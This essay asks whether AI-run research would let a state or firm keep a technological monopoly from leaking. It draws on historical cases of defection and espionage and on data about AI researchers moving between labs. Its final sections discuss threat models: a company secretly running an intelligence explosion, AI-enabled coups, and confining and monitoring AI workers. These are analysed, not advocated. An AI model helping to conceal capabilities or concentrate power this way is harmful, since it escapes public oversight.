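# Whether AI-Run Research Would Stop Technological Monopolies from Leaking

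## What is a technological monopoly, and how can one leak?

A technological monopoly is a position in which one state or firm alone can make or use an important technology. The United States held one in atomic weapons for four years after 1945, and a company holds a smaller one whenever it can build something its competitors cannot yet match. Such monopolies have usually not lasted. Scientists changed employers or countries, spies copied papers, competitors bought the product and took it apart, or others worked out the technology independently. Now suppose that thousands of copies of an AI system do the monopolist's research, proposing experiments, running them and judging the results, while a handful of humans steer. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes roughly this arrangement, with a very small team of scientists directing thousands of AI workers. A rival that wanted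 the monopolist's knowledge would have almost no one to hire, bribe or befriend. The question is whether the rival would still get that knowledge, and how soon.

The monopolist is the state, ruler or firm that holds the monopoly and wants to keep it. Its lead is the time a rival would need to match what the monopolist can do today. A lead can last longer than a monopoly. Once a second country has nuclear weapons, the monopoly is over, even if the first country's weapons stay better for decades. AI improves from month to month, so a company might hold a series of short monopolies, each on the newest level of ability, while its rivals are always at last year's level.

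A monopolist could also keep rivals down by force. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could use loyal AI systems to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building a competitor. This would make leaks irrelevant, but only for a monopolist that already had such dominance. Any other monopolist has to rely on its rivals not knowing how to build the technology.

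### Five leak channels

A leak channel is any route by which a rival gains the monopolist's capability. This includes the rival's own research, even though nothing leaks in the ordinary sense, because the monopolist still loses its position.

The best systematic evidence on these routes comes from ordinary industry. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 American manufacturing industries. It asked them to rate how well various methods work for learning about a competitor's new process or product, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Their average ratings fit under five headings.

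| Channel | Method in the survey | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who leave, defect or talk | Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| | Conversations with its employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Espionage | Not asked | – | – |
| Released products | Taking the product apart | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publication | Papers and technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| | Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
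| Rivals' own research | Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |

The managers also rated licensing highly (4.58 and 4.62), but a monopolist bent on staying alone does not sell licences.

People can leak know-how without defecting. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need unpublished know-how that would be slow and expensive to develop. They ask professional colleagues, and the colleagues most likely to have the answer often work for competing firms. A monopolist that keeps all its staff may still lose a good deal of know-how through these informal conversations.

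Espionage also runs mostly through people. The classic spy is an insider, a person with authorised access to the monopolist's secrets, like the spies inside the wartime atomic bomb project. Breaking into a computer network is the exception, because the thief may not need an insider. Released products leak to anyone who can buy or use them. A rival may be able to copy some of an AI model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the monopolist's. The monopolist has more control over publication than over any other channel, since it can stop publishing.

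Independent rediscovery happens when a rival reaches the same result through its own research, without copying. It does not involve the monopolist, so the monopolist cannot prevent it by vetting or dismissing staff. Getting rid of the researchers would therefore not stop the method that the managers rated highest.

The rating needs careful reading, though, because "independent research" in the survey mixes true rediscovery with work aimed at finding out what a competitor has done. One manager who tested the questionnaire described the second kind. The respondents were also judging commercial innovations, many of them fairly modest, in firms that were not guarding state secrets. And the averages hide large differences between industries. When Levin and colleagues grouped the industries by how they learned about new processes, personal contact mattered most in a group of 43, where hiring scored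 5.1 and independent research 4.6. In a larger group of 68, hiring scored 3.7 and independent research 5.0. They admit that the grouping fitted the data only loosely. Still, if it is even roughly right, a monopolist would have gained a lot by doing without researchers in the first group, but rather little in the second.

### What gets out

A rival can learn that something is possible, obtain a written method for doing it, or acquire the skill to make it work. These kinds of knowledge spread in different ways, and some are much harder to keep from rivals than others.

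The atomic bomb is the standard example of knowledge that a thing is possible. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), the physicist Henry Smyth discussed his 1945 official account of the American bomb project. He recalled that scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the project started, but learned only from the bombing of Hiroshima that someone could turn them into a weapon of practical military value. After that, he thought, it was "only a question of time" before any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could make a bomb. Smyth believed that published information and spying had mattered little compared with the known principles and the certainty of success. He had a reason to believe this, since he was defending his own report, and he admitted that nobody could really estimate the effect of either. But his basic point seems right.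 A monopolist gives this kind of knowledge away by using the technology in the open, whoever does its research.

A written method is anything that can be recorded in words, numbers, drawings or computer code. Smyth gives the example of how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons, a secret that his report left out. The effect nearly prevented the plutonium plant at Hanford from operating. The fact would fit on a scrap of paper and is only a curiosity to a general reader, but it was enormously valuable to someone designing a reactor.

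Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have from practice and have not written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents and computer files and transfer without personal contact. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into such a form.

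*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a sociological study of how a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure spread between laboratories, shows how much this matters in practice. A Canadian defence laboratory had the laser running early in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Most British physicists in the field learned that such a laser could be built from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article came out that June. Collins then interviewed people at the seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at five North American ones. None of them had managed to build one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited and telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or hired someone who had worked with one.

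Part of the reason was that laboratories deliberately withheld details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it", and never enough for anyone else to do it. But the larger difficulty was that the builders themselves did not know what made the device work. One of them could see only from long experience that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part everyone then thought insignificant. A British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run or say why, and gave up. Laboratories also treated unimportant details as important. One could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves its source had specified, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

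Collins studied a small, cheap device in a small set of laboratories, and he does not claim that building it always required contact. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with an improved version, which he mentions as a sign that reinvention was possible. He also found a later article detailed enough to list manufacturers' part numbers, so effort can turn some tacit knowledge into written method. Even then, one laboratory that decided to follow the article began by telephoning its authors.

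If this kind of know-how is what rivals lack, losing researchers hurts a monopolist more than losing documents, which will often help rivals less than they hoped. This is a large part of why replacing researchers with machines looks so attractive to a monopolist.

### The same question with AI researchers

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as layers of simple connected units, in which each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the model does its tasks well. The first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The learned weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough computing power can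 run the model.

Computing power, or "compute", means chips and the software and infrastructure needed to run them. A developer also needs algorithmic methods, which are ways of designing the network, choosing the data and running the training that produce a better model from the same computing power. Someone who steals the weights has the current model immediately but may not know how to make a better one. A rival that learns the methods can go on to build successive models, but it has to pay for its own training. In early 2026, a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including training. A rival also needs chips to make much use of either the weights or the methods.

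Weights don't fit neatly into the old division between written and tacit knowledge. Like the laser builder's feel for his transformer, the skills they contain were never written down, and even the model's developers can't work out most of them by reading the numbers. But weights are stored in a computer file, which anyone with access can copy without talking to anyone. A monopolist that moves its know-how from people's heads into weights has fewer people who could leak it, but must protect one very valuable file.

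A company need not sell access to its model, either. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), AI companies already use models internally, sometimes for a long time before releasing them, and may have strong strategic and economic reasons never to release their best future systems. A model used only inside the company gives rivals no product to examine, but it can still do a great deal of work there. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, since companies can use their most capable systems to develop the ones they release later.

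AI-run research is research in which AI systems choose, carry out and judge nearly all the work, with few or no human researchers. The research might be into drugs, weapons or AI itself, but people have tried hardest to measure automation in AI research, where it is a matter of degree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers do everything from the first idea to the analysis of results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and treats doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next as separate tasks to hand over. Companies have handed over decisions least so far, although Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude led 26% of its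 AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The risk of leaks depends heavily on how much of the research is automated. In the middle of the scale, AI systems do large chunks of the work under close human direction. A company could reach that point in every project and still keep nearly all the employees who understand the work. Leaks through people become less likely only when employees stop understanding the work or the company stops employing them.

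### When is a channel closed?

Monopolists have rarely had perfect secrecy and have often managed without it, so it would be the wrong standard. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, used data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year, and learned of a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months. Copying the technology took longer. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, managers in 89 of 129 industries said that duplicating a major unpatented product took one to three years, and managers in only two thought it couldn't be done in useful time. Firms coped by staying ahead of their rivals. In the largest group of industries, managers rated lead time 5.6 out of 7 for protecting the returns on a new product, and secrecy only 3.5.

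A channel counts as closed when too little knowledge leaks through it to matter, or when the knowledge arrives too late. It arrives too late if, by the time a rival can use it, the monopolist has advanced so far that it is worth little. This depends as much on how fast the monopolist advances as on its security. A rival can tolerate a delay of 18 months in an industry that changes every ten years, but the same delay could be ruinous if AI-run research packed several years of progress into one, as some forecasters expect.

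A leak is too thin when the rival cannot build on what it gets, such as the news that a method exists or a set of weights with no chips to run them on. Who receives the leak matters too. The managers typically thought that only three to five firms in their industry could duplicate a major innovation, so a secret could reach many people without harming the monopolist.

The diffusion rate is the share of the gap between leader and follower that copying closes in a year. Suppose that on some measure of ability the leader stands at 100 and the follower at 60. At a diffusion rate of a quarter, copying brings the follower 10 points in the first year. If the leader gains 10 more points from its own research than the follower does from its own, the gap stays at 40. At half that diffusion rate, the gap grows to 45 by the end of the year, even though secrets are still leaking.

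## How did defectors and spies break past monopolies?

The managers in Levin and colleagues' survey worked in ordinary commerce, where an engineer who joins a competitor usually risks a lawsuit at worst. Rulers who badly wanted to keep a technology forbade skilled workers to emigrate, threatened their families and executed spies, and often lost the technology anyway. In most of the well-known cases, someone who knew the work either left with that knowledge or leaked it from the inside. It is harder to establish how much the rival gained, since that person seldom brought everything the rival needed.

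### Emigrants and smugglers

Perhaps the earliest recorded case needed no insider. In the middle of the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China with help from the Byzantine emperor Justinian, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). China had by then been making silk for well over two thousand years. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) says the theft broke two monopolies, China's on producing silk and Persia's on trading it with the West. Byzantine workshops still had to learn to rear the worms and reel the thread, but one theft was enough because the eggs hatched and the worms bred.

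Venice tried to protect its glassmaking secrets by controlling where its glassmakers worked. The republic moved the furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291 and forbade the masters to work abroad, on pain of prison for the relatives they left behind. Some left anyway, and workshops in Antwerp and elsewhere were soon making good imitations of Venetian drinking glasses. Venice kept its lead in mirrors for longer, and Murano dominated the European trade in fine ones for about 150 years. In 1665 Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert set up a royal mirror company in Paris, and the French ambassador in Venice recruited Murano workers for it. Venetian diplomats coaxed and threatened them to return. Two died early in 1667, amid unproven rumours of poison, and most of the others soon went home, having taught their French colleagues as little as they could. French glassmakers, some of them already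 making mirrors in Normandy, still worked out the rest, and in 1672 Colbert felt able to ban Venetian mirrors. Before the end of the century the French were casting plates larger than anyone in Murano could blow.

In 1718 Britain made it a crime to entice skilled artisans abroad, and by the 1780s Parliament had banned textile workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. Americans still sought both. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, mention that George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme aimed at the British textile industry. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, whom Glitz and Meyersson quote, describes American agents roaming Britain in search of new machines and workers who could run and maintain them.

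Samuel Slater, the most famous of those workers, left on his own initiative. He had served a long apprenticeship at a Derbyshire mill run by Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered machines had transformed cotton spinning. Slater sailed for New York in 1789 without any drawings. In Rhode Island, the merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's, but nobody there could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with local woodworkers and smiths, and by the end of 1790 he had a mill running, 19 years after Arkwright opened his own at Cromford. Much like the laser builders whom Collins interviewed, Brown had the money and a copy of the device but lacked someone who had worked with one. Britain kept its ban on emigration until 1824 and its controls on machinery until 1843, by which time New England had a large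 cotton industry.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country did until the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949. Most of the American effort had gone into making the explosive material, either uranium enriched in the rare isotope 235 or plutonium bred in a reactor. Designing the weapon was a smaller job, but plutonium made it difficult. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously so often that a bomb that fired two pieces together, as the uranium bomb did, would blow itself apart too early. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core squeeze it from every side at once.

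Two Los Alamos physicists, working separately, gave Moscow the implosion design. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and secret Communist who came with the British delegation and helped to develop the implosion bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in *The fourth atomic spy*, rates his information as almost certainly the most useful that any spy there provided. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian Haynes recounts how Theodore Hall, then 19, went home on leave in 1944 and worked hard to find a Soviet intelligence officer. Having two sources helped Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, because he suspected that his agents' reports were disinformation and could check one man's account against the other's.

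Other spies reported on the production of uranium and plutonium. Russell McNutt, an engineer with a contractor, supplied designs for the plant at Oak Ridge. George Koval, born in America and trained as an engineer in Moscow, got there by luck when the US Army drafted him and chose his posting. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, handed over a tiny sample of uranium-235. Altogether the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, although they made up less than one in a thousand of the project's employees.

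Most of them acted out of political conviction. Fuchs had risked his life as a Communist student in Nazi Germany. He later accepted some money, but claimed he took it to prove his loyalty. But Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks Harry Gold, who carried documents for Fuchs, mainly wanted friendship and approval. Hall said in old age that he had worried about the balance of power, but Wellerstein is wary of an explanation given decades later and suspects that ego played a part. Either way, the United States could not have kept these people loyal by paying them more. It was also unlucky to have the Soviet Union as its rival, since few governments have had as many admirers among foreign scientists as the Soviets did in the 1930s and 1940s.

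The security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and opened letters, but Wellerstein notes that they caught no spies there. American codebreakers exposed Fuchs years later by deciphering Soviet cables, but by then the Soviet Union had its bomb.

Moscow learned some of what it needed from a public report rather than from spies. The US government released the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) recounts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the US bomb project, hoped it would draw a clear line between what his former staff could and could not discuss. Soviet translators worked quickly, but carefully enough to notice differences between two editions. The historian Michael Gordin argues that the Soviet project used the report as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve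 and a primer for thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. He gives published information more weight than Smyth, who wrote the report, did. The report deliberately left gaps, and spies filled some of them.

The Soviet project still had a vast amount to do, as David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, explained in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). In August 1945 the Soviets did not know where they would get their uranium. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were involved in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The engineers had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. They copied the American implosion design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. The 1949 test still came two years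 later than the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first promised.

Espionage also did not help the Soviet Union while its leaders ignored it. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941. The German army was approaching the city, Beria distrusted the source, and nobody acted on the report. Stalin approved a small project a year later, but did not make the bomb the state's highest priority until 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

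Historians broadly agree that the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb within a few years even without spies. By 1941, two of its physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated from published physics that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, says the Soviets would probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates that the spies saved about two years. Soviet scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb independently, which is further evidence of their ability.

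These dates are only informed guesses. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to estimate because Soviet scientists redid all the work themselves. Gordin is sure that the secrets spared Soviet scientists a lot of uncertainty, but he considers it an open question whether they saved any time. That seems too sceptical, because Kurchatov, who read the stolen material, told his superiors that it let the project skip many laborious stages, and checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But a stock of ordinary material could be worth almost as much as the secrets. Kurchatov reckoned that 100 tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found in a German town in 1945, saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

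A couple of years may still have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, and some historians think he changed his mind partly because he had the bomb by then.

### A metallurgist with a shopping list

Uranium enrichment technology leaked again in the 1970s, this time from a consortium instead of a single state. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed URENCO to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects at the outer wall. They never had a strict monopoly, because the Soviet Union had centrifuges too, but no one else had access to the know-how.

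Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO in 1972. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. His employer grew suspicious and moved him to other work, and at the end of 1975 he went to Pakistan and stayed. He took centrifuge designs with him and knew which European companies made the parts. That knowledge may have been worth as much as the designs, since Pakistan could not yet make many of the components and bought them from those companies. Khan's laboratory enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 and needed several more years to produce enough for weapons. Khan had been an insider, a spy and a departing employee. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya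 and North Korea.

### What is the stolen knowledge worth?

Famous spies are a poor guide to the average value of spying. The best measurement comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, logged the reports that its informants sent from the West. Its database recorded each item's date, source and subject keywords, and survived the fall of the regime by luck. The final version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) covers 1970 to 1989 and, according to the American Economic Association, uses a sample of 151,627 pieces of information across 16 sectors of industry.

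In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign reports to sectors, then compared each East German sector's total factor productivity (how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital) with that of the same sector in West Germany. They tested whether sectors that had received more reports, relative to their output, closed more of the gap over the next three years, controlling for patenting and the size of the initial gap.

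The Stasi may have sent its spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make spying look more effective than it was. Two methods of addressing this problem gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. One looked at information from informants who were already in place in 1970, and the other at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. In the sectors where the Stasi was busiest, 18 other developed countries showed no similar pattern of catching up with West Germany.

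Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Their earlier working paper put the loss at about 6%, so the size of the effect depends considerably on the estimation method, though both versions found a clear benefit.

Even if the larger figure is right, East Germany remained far behind. By the working paper's estimate, West German industry was nearly three times as productive in 1989. If West German productivity is set at 100, East Germany's was about 35, and a 13.3% loss without espionage would have put it at about 30. Two decades of one of the most successful espionage programmes on record had therefore closed perhaps 5 points of a 70-point gap. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two versions of the study.

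A small share of the Stasi's reports produced most of the benefit from its spying. The Stasi graded many of its reports and rated 2.8% of those very valuable. Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effect for these and no detectable effect for the two-thirds graded as average, although some reports with low grades also seemed to help. Spying helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers there could understand and use what they received. Similarly, Soviet spies were so useful to the Soviet bomb project partly because the country's physicists were so good.

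Copying also displaced original work. Sectors that received more stolen information went on to apply for fewer patents. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson calling espionage "a way to keep up", not a strategy for world leadership. The historian Kristie Macrakis says there that East Germany copied the IBM 360 mainframe of the 1960s but got stuck when it tried to make its own advanced memory chip. In computers and electronics, the sector that the Stasi targeted most, West Germany's productivity advantage still grew from about 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, though Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 6.6 times without the spying.

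East Germany was a planned economy under a trade embargo, with few legal ways to learn from the West, so a modern rival might gain less from spying or might use it better. For more recent evidence, this time on the victims, Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against American firms between 1995 and 2024. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Firms that spies had targeted without success showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the theft itself did the damage. In one failed attempt, David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, copied trade secrets to a thumb drive before leaving for a job with a Japanese competitor in Shanghai, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

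The lost revenue was concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli take this to mean that spying hurts most where the key technology is well established, which again suggests that a fast-moving leader is better protected. They also found hardly any signs that the victims had become more careful. The firms kept hiring Chinese graduates in science and engineering and patenting with foreign inventors much as before. Perhaps the firms expected to lose more by doing without those people than from another theft.

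### Leaving for another laboratory

In today's AI industry, the same knowledge can move without any crime. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported two senior departures from Google in one week of June. John Jumper, who led the protein-folding project AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, was going to OpenAI.

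Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has left Google twice. *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that he left in 2021 and founded a start-up, Google brought him back for about $2.7 billion, and he stayed for less than two years. The article also notes that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic to help train its models. Less famous researchers move too. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind now go to Anthropic.

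These reports show who moved, but not which methods they took with them. Departing researchers may not legally take documents or use trade secrets, but no contract can make them forget which approaches failed, or how large a training run has to be before a new idea helps. Slater took this sort of tacit knowledge to Rhode Island, and a new employer very likely gets some of it. As long as researchers move this freely, a company will struggle to remain the only provider of an ability for long, unless its lead depends on something they can't take with them, such as chips.

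The law affects how freely researchers can move to competitors. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, has refused since the nineteenth century to enforce most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. Michigan repealed a similar rule in 1985, apparently by accident. The economists Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in other states that did not enforce such agreements, and found in 2009 that the change had reduced job moves by about 8%. This effect is modest, so a monopolist could not prevent leaks through departing employees with non-competes alone. They might still help in a fast-moving field, where much of what a researcher knows could go out of date during a year's enforced wait.

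### The monopolies that lasted

These cases are a biased sample, because a monopoly that ends in a defection leaves behind trials, memoirs and angry letters from ambassadors, while one that lasted, or that rivals never noticed, leaves very little evidence. Some secrets did last. The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, kept their obstetric forceps secret for about a century, and it must have helped that so few people knew. Some other owners guarded a secret so closely that the knowledge was eventually lost, even to them.

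The bias also runs the other way, because successful spies leave few traces. For the first five years of the atomic age, nobody in the West knew about the spies at Los Alamos, and the FBI learned about Koval only long after he had left for Moscow. Germany did not discover the wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, and the British public heard about it only in 1974. People still cite it as a triumph of secrecy, but John Cairncross, who is also thought to have sent Moscow the British report on the bomb, worked there and passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union.

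A better test counts failed recruitment attempts as well as successful ones, and Haynes's interview describes many failures. In early 1942 Moscow sent its New York station a list of leading American scientists to recruit, but the station made no progress with any of them. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, rejected every known approach. The US Army sent the chemist Clarence Hiskey to a post in rural Canada after the FBI saw him with a Soviet officer, and it dismissed another chemist, Martin Kamen, for having lunch with a Soviet diplomat. A hidden microphone recorded the physicist Joseph Weinberg offering his notes to a Communist organiser. Any one recruitment was therefore quite likely to fail. The monopoly broke because the project employed so many people that a handful of willing spies succeeded, and two of them happened to know the implosion design.

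So the cases can't show what proportion of monopolies leak, or how quickly. They are better evidence of how leaks happen and how often they required a disloyal or departing person. Rivals have not always needed one. Soviet engineers, for example, copied the American B-29 bomber from aircraft that had landed in Siberia.

| Case | Main channels | How long the monopoly lasted | What the rival still had to do | Did it need a disloyal or departing person? |
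|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk | Smuggled eggs | Over 2,000 years | Rear the worms, set up workshops | No, travellers took the eggs |
| Venetian mirrors | Emigration, rivals' own research | About 150 years | Train its own glassmakers | Departing workers helped, but most went home |
| British cotton spinning | Emigration | 19 years, as against the United States | Rebuild the machines from memory | Yes, a departing one |
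| American atomic bomb | Espionage, publication, rivals' own research | 4 years | Find uranium, build reactors and plants | No, but disloyal insiders probably saved about two years |
| URENCO centrifuge | Espionage and emigration | Never a strict monopoly | Buy parts, build and run a plant | Probably, and Khan was both |
| West German industry, 1970–1989 | Espionage | No single monopoly | Put the reports to use in its factories | Yes, mostly disloyal employees |
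| AI laboratories today | Changing employers | Short leads only | Pay for chips and training | Departing people help, without being disloyal |

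## Why might AI-run research stop the leaks?

Slater, Fuchs and Khan had all learned the technology by working on it, and their employers could not take that knowledge back. A monopolist that could do without such people would have much less to fear from them. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. Past monopolists lost their secrets mainly through people who knew the work.
2. They kept those people, despite the risk, because the research needed them.
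3. AI systems will be able to do that research instead.
4. A monopolist can confine AI workers, monitor them, question them and erase their memories at little cost.
5. The monopolist can therefore remove the people without losing the research, and the leaks that ran through them stop.

People who have made parts of this argument mostly worried about whistleblowers rather than rivals. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a company hiding the fact that its AI systems are improving AI so fast that they will soon surpass people in every field that matters. It considers this somewhat unlikely but plausible. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power in a country. A whistleblower only has to show that something alarming is happening, while a rival needs a source who knows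 enough to explain how to do it. But both depend on insiders, so both get harder as fewer people work on the research.

### Why earlier monopolists put up with the risk

The wartime atomic bomb project tried most of the precautions then available. At Los Alamos, military police guarded the checkpoints day and night. When the physicist Richard Feynman sent his wife puzzles in code, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Elsewhere, undercover agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch suspects, according to the US National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

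Information still leaked from the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) bases its figure on the number of leak investigations the project generated. The National Counterintelligence Center counts only about a hundred instances of espionage and attributes most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance. Loyal employees leak too, so even a monopolist that vets its employees well gains something by having fewer of them.

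General Groves relied above all on compartmentation, giving each person only the information their job required. His staff split up the blueprints for the production plants so that no one could learn much from any one part. They gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what it made.

Many of the scientists hated compartmentation. Leo Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that people on the project had been slow to realise they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the relevant facts were held in different compartments. He thought this had delayed the project by 18 months. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, comparing the work to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded that the army had to be strict, but regretted the wasted talent and time. Groves, however, believed compartmentation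 made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks.

How the project ran Los Alamos is better evidence than Szilard's 18 months, which is one critic's guess, or Groves's defense of his own policy. Oppenheimer insisted that his scientists needed weekly meetings to discuss one another's problems, and according to the museum's account, this openness was an exception to the rules elsewhere. So the project accepted more risk of leaks to get its hardest research done, and the Soviet spies Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos.

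Secrecy may have damaged Soviet weapons research as well. In a book reviewed by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that Soviet scientists came to focus on "correct" procedures and sometimes faked results. She blames rigid planning, shortages and political interference as well as secrecy, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from secrecy alone.

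Wartime projects also needed talented people too badly to turn them all away over security doubts. In June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. About two weeks later Groves ordered that he be cleared, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves later admitted that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him. Groves was right about Oppenheimer, but Fuchs, whom the British recruited, spied for the Soviet Union. In Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, the physicist Rudolf Peierls recalls wanting help with bomb theory in 1940, when most competent theoreticians were already doing important work. He knew Fuchs was good and recruited him despite some difficulty over his security clearance.

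### Replacing the researchers

People whom a project can't replace have some power over it. Davidson makes a similar point about politics in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the help of many others, who have scruples and may refuse. In Ghana, discontent after one military coup was so widespread that the officers eventually returned the country to a more democratic government. Davidson thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such rulers need. A monopolist could likewise use AI to stop depending on researchers, and would no longer have to keep anyone it distrusted.

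According to Forethought, many employees at AI companies now need access to the most powerful models because they are building the next ones. Once AI systems can do that work, a company could replace these people, potentially leaving only its senior leaders with access to the best systems. Companies will probably also restrict access as their models become more dangerous, but a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. Davidson and his co-authors add that AI could develop new weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. These arguments all assume that AI surpasses the top human experts in the relevant fields.

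This could happen even if the monopolist doesn't care about secrecy. Software engineers are very expensive, and an automated process runs more slowly if it has to wait for people to check each step. A company that kept all its researchers out of loyalty might fall behind a competitor that didn't. Or the company's researchers might stay on the payroll while AI systems took over the important work, and gradually stop understanding it. Either way, fewer people would have anything important to leak.

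But the number of insiders could rise before it falls. While AI systems still need human direction, they make each researcher more productive, which can make it worth hiring more. One reviewer of *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* also doubted that companies would override their employees' wishes or reorganise so quickly. The paper treats this as a fairly small obstacle if senior leaders are determined, which seems right for a company under heavy competitive pressure.

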